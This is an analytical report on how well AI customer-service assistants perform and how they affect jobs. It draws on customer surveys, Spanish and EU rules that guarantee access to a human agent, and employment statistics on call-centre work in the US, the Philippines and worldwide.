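*AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (Qualtrics, 2025) reports that nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit, almost four times the rate for AI in general. Qualtrics surveyed 20,001 consumers online in 14 countries in the third quarter of 2025, with quotas for age, gender and income.

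Respondents said which tasks they had recently used AI for and what they got out of it. They reported no benefit 13 points more often for customer support than for the average AI task. They gave each of three positive answers 10 to 12 points less often: that it was easy or convenient, that it saved time, and that it gave useful ideas or information.

"Failure rate" is a loose term here, because a customer can save time and still leave without a refund. More than four in five users reported some benefit, but Home of Direct Commerce's *AI cynicism threatens loyalty*, which covers the same research, reports that only 35% of people worldwide said AI support solved their problem. If both figures describe the same users, about 45% got some benefit but no solution. Firms would log many of those chats as contained.

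The comparison with other uses of AI is also somewhat unfair. People choose to ask a chatbot for a recipe, but they use a company's assistant when something has gone wrong and they may have wanted a person. Qualtrics didn't compare AI support with human support in this survey. Overall satisfaction with companies rose three points over the year, to 79%, so any damage from AI support was too small to reverse the trend.

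Qualtrics sells AI customer-service agents and software for collecting customer feedback, so it gains if firms believe that most AI support is poor and needs better measurement. This is a reason to rely more on its detailed figures than on its headlines.

### Company chatbots and ChatGPT

Many customers now take their questions to a general AI tool instead of the company's chatbot. Gartner (2026), which sells research and advice to service managers, surveyed 3,566 business and private customers in February and March 2026. In their latest service interaction, they were about three times as likely to have used an outside tool such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot as the company's own chatbot. Use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots had not changed significantly since 2022.

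Gartner (2026), a later release from the same survey, reports that 7% of customers had used a company chatbot or digital assistant, which implies that roughly one in five had used outside tools. If an assistant took only 7% of contacts and otherwise performed as in the earlier worked example, it would save about 3% of human work instead of 26%.

But firms vary widely around this average. Klarna's assistant took two-thirds of the company's chats in its first month. Gartner's category also seems to include scripted bots, and some callers may not think of an automated phone voice as a chatbot.

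Gartner blames past bad experiences for the gap between the 7% and the 49% of customers who were willing to use a chatbot. But the 49% said they would have been willing to use one "if the company had provided one", so part of the gap may exist because many of them weren't offered one.

Outside tools such as ChatGPT probably reduce human agents' work too, but company logs wouldn't record this. ChatGPT can explain a warranty or suggest how to reset a router, but it normally can't see the customer's account. Eric Keller, a Gartner analyst, says customers still contact the company for transactions, account questions and complex issues. Firms would then receive fewer contacts, but longer ones on average, and might wrongly credit their own assistants with the drop in volume.

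The saving may be modest, because many of these customers would otherwise have used a search engine. Smart Customer Service's *More Than Half of Customer Service Journeys Start on Third-Party Platforms* reports an earlier Gartner survey in which 51% of service journeys began on platforms such as Google, YouTube and ChatGPT, most often on search engines.

### What customers like about assistants

Half of customers in Gartner (2026) said their interactions were easier when companies used generative AI, although 87% thought it essential that they could reach a person. Sinch, which sells messaging services to businesses, found in *Shoppers are growing skeptical about AI* (2026) that whether shoppers prefer AI or a person depends on the question.

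The assistants' clearest advantage is speed. They answer at once, whereas people who phoned Social Security in September 2025 waited an average of about 46 minutes to speak to an employee.

Assistants also make long opening hours affordable. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. Few firms would pay for that to answer a handful of questions overnight.

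An assistant that works in several languages could be most useful to customers who speak a less common language that the firm could not afford to staff properly. By the square-root rule, a centre with enough work to keep 20 human agents constantly busy needs about 25 if every agent can answer every customer. If that work is split evenly between five languages and each agent speaks only one, the centre needs about 30.

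Some people would probably also rather tell software than a person that they can't pay a bill. If they would otherwise not have contacted the company, these contacts help the customer without reducing human agents' work.

Customers seem to object mainly to the assistants' results. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 US adults commissioned by Parloa, which sells AI service agents. About 85% said they were likely to accept an automated system that resolved their issue nine times out of ten. However, it is easy to agree to such a hypothetical, and only 13.6% currently trusted AI with complex requests.

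### What customers do after a failure

In Parloa's poll, more than half of respondents admitted trying to get round a chatbot, and 43.9% of those, or over a fifth of all respondents, had shouted "human" or "person" down the phone. More than half would give an automated system only three minutes. The biggest frustration was a bot that doesn't understand them for 25.9% of respondents and long hold times for 22.8%, so customers who leave the bot for a human queue may then be frustrated by the wait.

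One failure can also affect later contacts. Only 27% of customers in Gartner's survey would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. If the other 73% did refuse, an assistant that failed 35% of its users each time would have only about 41% of its original users still willing to use it after three contacts each. In the worked example, a drop in the assistant's share of contacts from 60% to 40% would cut the saving from 26% to about 18%.

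Real customers are probably more forgiving than that. They may have no other quick option, or they may not remember which company's bot annoyed them. At the telecommunications company that replaced its phone menu with speech recognition, the extra demand for human agents was temporary.

Other customers spend less or leave. Qualtrics' respondents said they had cut or stopped their spending after 47% of bad experiences. This figure covers every kind of bad experience, including late deliveries and rude staff, so it doesn't measure the damage from assistants. Genesys' *2026 State of CX*, based on 5,811 consumers, reports that a failed handoff from bot to person makes one in five want to quit a brand entirely. Genesys sells contact-centre software that handles such handoffs, and customers who want to quit may not do so. Measuring the real loss would take a randomised comparison of customers'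 later purchases.

### Laws that guarantee a person

Spain has gone further than the EU as a whole. Its Law 10/2025 lets customers ask for a person and bans fully automated customer service, according to the legal publisher Tirant (2025). The law took effect on 28 December 2025, and KPMG (2026) notes that firms have until 28 December 2026 to adapt.

The law (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) covers basic services such as energy, water, transport and post, as well as large companies in other sectors. Sector rules take precedence in finance and telecoms. Firms can't avoid the law by outsourcing their contact centres or moving them abroad. Accredited auditors must check firms' service measurements every year, which could give outsiders better data than most companies publish now.

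The law firm Monlex advises companies to let callers switch from a phone menu or bot to a person at any point in the call. It gives the waiting standard as answering 95% of calls in under three minutes. According to Clifford Chance's *Píldoras legales sobre protección de consumidores (I)* (2026), a call counts as answered once the caller can explain why they are calling and ask for personal attention. On that wording, an assistant that picks up immediately might count as answering the call, even if the caller then waits much longer for a human agent.

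If the standard applies to the wait for a person, it isn't very demanding. By the usual queueing formulas, a centre with a load of 100 and eight-minute calls could meet it with about 106 people on duty, fewer than the 110 in the earlier example. Only centres that let long queues build up would have to hire.

Before the European Commission published its latest proposal, the legal blog Inside Privacy explained that a chatbot generally can't be a firm's only contact channel in the EU, but that consumers have no right across all sectors to insist on a person. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) reports that the Commission listed customer-service chatbots among the problems in its 2025 consultation.

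The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a general ban on online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, with Commission fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. A chat window that deliberately hid the way to a human agent might fall under that ban. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the act entered into force.

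A right to speak to a person would raise escalation rates, but the effect on human work depends on which customers use it. In the worked example, the assistant takes 60,000 contacts and escalates 35% of them. Suppose a quarter of those customers now ask for a person at once, and each takes the normal eight minutes.

| Who asks for a person at once | Escalation rate | Human work saved |
|---|---|---|
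| Nobody (the original example) | 35% | 26% |
| A random quarter of customers | 51% | 20% |
| Only customers whom the assistant would have escalated anyway | 35% | 30% |

The saving falls if customers skip an assistant that could have helped them, but rises if they mostly skip chats that would have failed, because each failed chat takes human agents two extra minutes. Real customers would do some of both. Letting customers switch easily to a person could also persuade more of them to try the assistant, since unwilling customers most often told Gartner that this option might change their minds.

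## How many jobs have gone across the industry?

Most companies don't disclose how many people answer their customers, so industry-wide estimates come from surveys of service managers and from employment statistics. Losses so far appear to be a few per cent of jobs over two or three years, but it is much less clear how many of them AI caused.

### What service managers report

In Gartner's autumn 2025 survey of 321 customer-service leaders, 20% had reduced human agents because of AI, while 55% had kept staffing stable and were handling more customers (Gartner, 2025). According to Outsource Accelerator's *AI not replacing customer service jobs*, 74% of organisations had put at least one AI application into use, so about two-thirds of the firms that hadn't cut staff were already using AI.

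A later Gartner survey of 275 leaders put the share that had cut staff at 21%, as Gibson reported in November 2026. Assistants improved a great deal between the two surveys, but the share of firms cutting staff apparently didn't rise with them. (With samples of this size, a real change of about six points in either direction could have gone unnoticed.)

The average cut among the 21% was 16.7% of the workforce over the previous 18 months. If headcount at the other 79% didn't change, that comes to 3.5% across all respondents, or a little over 2% a year. This average counts a firm with 20 human agents the same as one with 20,000, so the share of all jobs lost could be quite different.

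The 3.5% may be too low, because some managers probably don't count an unfilled vacancy as a job cut. Gartner's April 2026 figures, including the 31% who had made or planned layoffs, come from the same autumn 2025 survey as the 20%. In that survey, 63% of leaders said they were shrinking their front line by not replacing people who leave. Since 55% reported stable staffing, at least 18% must have given both answers, if Gartner asked everyone both questions. Some of them were probably describing plans to shrink.

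In the later survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze, 39% were moving human agents to other parts of the business, and only 20% used forced reductions. A complete freeze would cut a team by 16.7% in about six months at the average turnover in MaxContact's UK survey. Only 21% of leaders have smaller teams, so many of the freezes must be partial or recent.

### How many firms have rehired?

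Gibson also reports that 7% of leaders had rehired people after earlier cuts and that 11% planned to do so within 18 months. Since 21% had cut staff because of AI, at most a third of those firms have rehired. The true share is lower if some of the 7% were reversing cuts they had made for other reasons.

Gartner (2026) forecast in February that half of the companies that attributed cuts to AI would rehire by 2027. Half of the 21% is 10.5% of all leaders, so the 7% is at most two-thirds of the forecast level. About a third of the planned rehiring would cover the rest, although some of those plans may run into 2028. The forecast is also easy to meet because it includes people who do similar work "under different job titles", and a firm that brings back five people out of 100 presumably counts the same as one that brings back all of them.

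Rehiring on this scale would leave most of the loss in place. Even if the 7% had made average cuts and then rehired everyone they cut, the reduction across all respondents would only fall from 3.5% to 2.3%.

Press coverage can't supply the missing figures, because companies have little reason to announce that they have reversed job cuts. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that rehiring has become common enough to be nicknamed the "AI boomerang", but that its true frequency is hard to know. Its customer-service example is Klarna, which appears to have hired only a small number of human agents.

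### What counts as AI?

The consultancy Roland Berger surveyed more than 550 service managers in the Americas, Europe and Asia between November 2025 and March 2026 for *Customer service in the age of AI* (2026). It found that 54% said they used AI in customer service, down from about 95% a year earlier. Roland Berger attributes the fall mainly to managers defining AI more strictly and excluding tools that are closer to ordinary automation. Firms had also dropped some pilots that saved little money.

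Even the stricter definition covers many kinds of tool. Among firms using AI, 57% had automated status updates, such as late-parcel messages, and 55% had agent-assist tools. Only 17% had autonomous systems that handle a request from start to finish. The study is therefore better evidence about AI in general than about assistants.

Roland Berger reports an average headcount reduction of 11.8% across firms using AI, but this must be the average among only the firms that made cuts, about a quarter of respondents. If it covered every firm using AI, that quarter would have cut 47% of their staff on average, whereas the most common answer was 6% to 10%. The average reduction across all firms using AI is therefore about 3%.

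| Survey | Firms that cut staff because of AI | Average cut at those firms | Implied average across all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, autumn 2025 | 20% | Not reported | – |
| Gartner, reported November 2026 | 21% | 16.7% over 18 months | 3.5% |
| Roland Berger, November 2025 to March 2026 | About a quarter of the 54% using AI | 11.8% | 1.6% |

Roland Berger found no firm in China that had cut more than 20% of its service staff. It suggests Chinese companies had already moved many contacts to digital self-service, which left less human work for AI to remove. T-Tech's system likewise saved much less human time where a scripted chatbot was already in place.

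Managers have also scaled back their plans for automation. The share planning almost complete automation fell from 36% to 17% in a year, while the share planning to bring outsourced work back in-house rose from 13% to 25%, though the two surveys reached different people. A firm that brings work in-house may report more human agents of its own while the total falls, if the outsourcer loses more jobs than the firm creates.

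### Worldwide employment

*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, estimates that the number of people working in call centres worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, the only such falls in records since 2009, and the most recent was the steepest.

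The fall began in high-income countries and then spread. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment followed the same trend as other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It then stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing. An ordinary slowdown would presumably have affected both. Half of the former call-centre workers in those countries who moved to another job went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

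The analyst firm Cavell estimates that there were 15.3 million human agents worldwide in 2025. If Revelio's percentage applied to that total, roughly 850,000 jobs would have gone since the peak. But *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Cavell expects the number of agents to grow to 16.8 million by 2029. Cavell thinks automation will prevent another 1.9 million jobs from being created, so its forecast without automation would be about 18.7 million. The two companies may count different people. Revelio's count is more useful than a forecast for measuring what has already happened.

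Call-centre employment is still rising in the Philippines, the largest centre for outsourced phone work. Contact centres and related back-office firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a 3.7% increase to 1.68 million, according to the industry association's figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Growth used to be faster, as Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that call-centre employment there nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, which implies about 7% a year.

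The association has also lowered its 2028 target for jobs across the wider outsourcing industry, which now employs about 1.9 million people. Its 2022 plan was for 2.5 million jobs, but it now expects between 1.85 million and 2.14 million. The lower estimate would mean a small loss of jobs. Its president, Jack Madrid, cited AI adoption, changes in what buyers want and competition from other countries.

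The association apparently expects the industry to get less business. It cut its revenue target by about the same proportion as its jobs target, from $59 billion to between $43.3 billion and $50.5 billion, so expected revenue per worker is still about $23,500. That figure should have risen if the association expected AI to let each person do much more paid work. Business could fall because clients' own assistants answer more contacts, or because of cheaper competitors abroad.

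### What the outsourcers are planning

Outsourcers would be among the first to lose work to AI assistants, but their public statements are mostly about costs. TP, formerly Teleperformance, wants to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost reductions, according to Revelio Labs. Those savings could come from offices or software as well as staff.

The chief executive of TaskUs has said that AI could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. An outsourcer that passed such savings on to its clients would need 33% to 100% more work to keep its revenue steady. If it won that work from competitors, its own headcount would be a poor indicator of the industry's.

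Konecta, another outsourcer, plans about 700 new jobs at an AI-focused centre in Lisbon (Macayan, 2026, *Konecta plans 700 Lisbon jobs as it opens AI-focused delivery center*), but its total workforce could still shrink. A better measure would be each outsourcer's total headcount each year, alongside the number of contacts its staff answered.

### The United States

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), based on a survey of employers, puts the number of customer service representatives in the US at 2,595,750 in May 2025. This was 130,180 (4.8%) fewer than a year earlier, while total employment rose by 0.8%, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses in roles exposed*. The figure includes people who work outside contact centres, such as at service desks in shops.

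Part of the 4.8% annual fall probably happened earlier, in 2022 or 2023. The bureau combines six survey rounds spread over three years, and each annual release replaces only the two oldest. If it simply averaged the rounds, a 4.8% fall would mean that the two newest were about 14% below the two they replaced, which dated from late 2021 and spring 2022. The actual method is more complicated, so the 14% is only a rough guide.

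A separate household survey gives a better idea of the timing. *Employed full time*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, covers only full-time employees.

| Year | Full-time customer service representatives, US | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,863,000 | – |
| 2022 | 2,097,000 | +12.6% |
| 2023 | 2,157,000 | +2.9% |
| 2024 | 1,936,000 | −10.2% |
| 2025 | 1,928,000 | −0.4% |

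Nearly all of the US decline came between 2023 and 2024, when assistants were still weak. Alibaba's assistant, for example, finished about 2% of chats in its Taobao trial in August 2024. Employment then hardly changed in 2025, as assistants got better. This timing weakens the case that assistants caused most of the decline. But the employment figures come from a household survey, which reaches few people in any single occupation, so one year's change can be off by several percentage points. Managers may also have stopped hiring in 2024 because of what they expected assistants to do later.

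The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects automation to keep reducing these jobs. Its *Customer Service Representatives* projects a loss of 141,800 jobs, or 5%, between 2025 and 2035. The employer survey recorded almost as large a loss in the year to May 2025. The bureau's previous projection was a decline from 2.8 million jobs in 2024 to 2.7 million in 2034, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2025). Its estimate for 2025 is 2,666,000, which is already about the level projected for 2034.

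### Fewer young recruits

Who gets these jobs has also changed, which the totals don't show. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed records up to June 2026 from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up, and customer service is in the most exposed fifth.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and grown by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). That gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

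Employment of customer service representatives has also fallen among people aged 30 and under and grown among older people, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which is updated monthly. A hiring freeze would produce this result, since most recruits are young and the staff who stay get older. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to reduced hiring rather than to more people leaving. The decline among younger workers is a little surprising, because agent-assist tools help new human agents the most and so should make inexperienced recruits more attractive.

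The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they adjust for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Their sample includes only employers that stayed with ADP throughout the period.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in earlier downturns. They used government data to compare workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, in exposed industries and in others. In the recent period, young people's employment in exposed industries fell by about 16% relative to the other groups. It also fell by about 15% around the 2001 recession and 18% around the 2008–09 recession, before language models existed.

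In earlier downturns, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, but this time their employment seems to have risen slightly. Meng and Chen conclude that the data are consistent with young people having less access to these jobs but can't establish that AI is the cause.

Researchers also disagree about whether AI has had an effect at all. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites one study in which adjusting for remote work considerably weakened the apparent effect of AI, and others that found no distinct decline in junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar adjustment and still found the gap.

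### What else could explain the losses?

**The end of the pandemic boom** could account for much of the US decline. The number of full-time representatives rose by 294,000 between 2021 and 2023, then fell by 229,000 by 2025. That reversed about three-quarters of the rise, leaving 3.5% more of these workers than in 2021. If firms had hired extra people for a temporary surge in contacts, they would have cut back even without AI. This explanation fits the 2024 drop better than it fits Revelio's figures, in which the worldwide fall was still getting steeper in the latest quarter.

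**Higher interest rates** make firms look for savings, and managers can cut customer service quickly. But rates peaked well before 2026, and the gap for young workers kept widening. Interest rates should also affect call-centre jobs and other office jobs alike, so it is hard to use them to explain why the two diverged in middle-income countries. Meng and Chen still couldn't rule out an effect of interest rates in their data.

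**Offshoring** moves jobs between countries without changing the worldwide total, so it can't by itself explain a 5.3% global fall. Even if all 60,000 jobs that the Philippines added in 2025 had come from the United States, they would account for less than half of the US loss in the employer survey. Other countries also take US work, so offshoring's share of that loss could be larger.

AI may also speed up offshoring. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that "we can trade labor more easily across countries" when software removes language barriers. In that case, an American agent's job would move to a person abroad. Offshore agents also compete with AI assistants on price. Gartner predicts that by 2030 a resolution by generative AI will cost more than $3, which is more than many offshore human agents cost today, according to Sellers.

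The Straits Times mentions a bill to keep call centres in the United States and similar proposals from the country's telecoms regulator. Clients might postpone expansion in the Philippines because of these proposals, and the resulting drop in hiring could look like an effect of AI.

**Using AI as a cover story** for job cuts affects the surveys more than the employment statistics. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, says wider economic conditions influenced most recent headcount reductions. Managers who cut staff to save money may prefer to attribute the cuts to AI, or may overestimate what it has done, as Commonwealth Bank seems to have. The 21% in Gartner's survey therefore probably includes some firms that would have made cuts anyway, which offsets some of the undercounting from unfilled vacancies.

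### Jobs that disappear without layoffs

Layoff counts could miss most of the lost jobs, because employers can also cut jobs by not replacing people who leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 289,500 openings a year for customer service representatives, equal to about 11% of the workforce, all of them to replace people who retire or move to another occupation. Leaving fewer than half of such openings unfilled would have been enough to cut the 130,180 jobs lost in the year to May 2025.

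A single firm can shrink much faster than that by not replacing people who leave. Roughly half of human agents leave the job after a year, according to a McKinsey figure in Value The Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry*. Many of them presumably take similar work at another company, so their leaving doesn't shrink the occupation. If most employers froze hiring at the same time, those people couldn't find similar work, and the occupation would start to shrink as fast as the firms.

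When an outsourcer cuts jobs, its client's headcount doesn't change, and US statistics can miss the cuts too. Business support services, the industry that includes US call-centre contractors, employs only 8% of US customer service representatives, or about 213,000 people. Much of the outsourced work for American customers is done abroad, so US employment figures don't change if an AI assistant takes over those calls.

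Global totals such as Revelio's include these workers, at least in principle, so they are less likely to miss such cuts. But they can't show which client reduced its volume or why.

### Data that could separate the causes

Each cause should leave a different pattern in the records of a firm and its outsourcers.

| Cause | Customers' contacts, including those the assistant handles | Human working time per contact | Human agents in all countries together | Waiting times |
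|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants and agent-assist tools | Steady or rising | Falls | Fall | Steady or shorter |
| End of a boom | Fall | Steady | Fall | Steady |
| Offshoring | Steady | Steady | Steady, with fewer at home | Steady |
| Cost-cutting that managers attribute to AI | Steady | Steady | Fall | Longer |

A firm may introduce an assistant that works but cut too many staff at the same time, so waits lengthen even though AI has saved some labour. Human agents also answer fewer contacts when customers give up in a long queue, so the firm has to count attempted calls as well as answered ones.

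Most large firms already hold these records but rarely publish them. The Social Security Administration's figures come closest, because they cover calls, staff and waiting times over several years.

Meng and Chen similarly ask for employers' records of recruitment, replacement and dismissals, linked to the date when each workplace began using AI. Researchers could then check whether a firm stopped filling vacancies before or after its assistant started taking contacts. Such comparisons would still need care because, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, firms choose when to adopt AI, and some change their hiring in anticipation.

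An outsourcer could make a cleaner comparison with its own records, because it serves many clients from the same buildings, with the same wages and local labour market. If the teams whose clients introduced an AI assistant shrank, and those for similar clients without one didn't, interest rates and the local economy would be unlikely explanations. The outsourcer would also have to check that the clients whose teams shrank hadn't moved their calls to a competitor.
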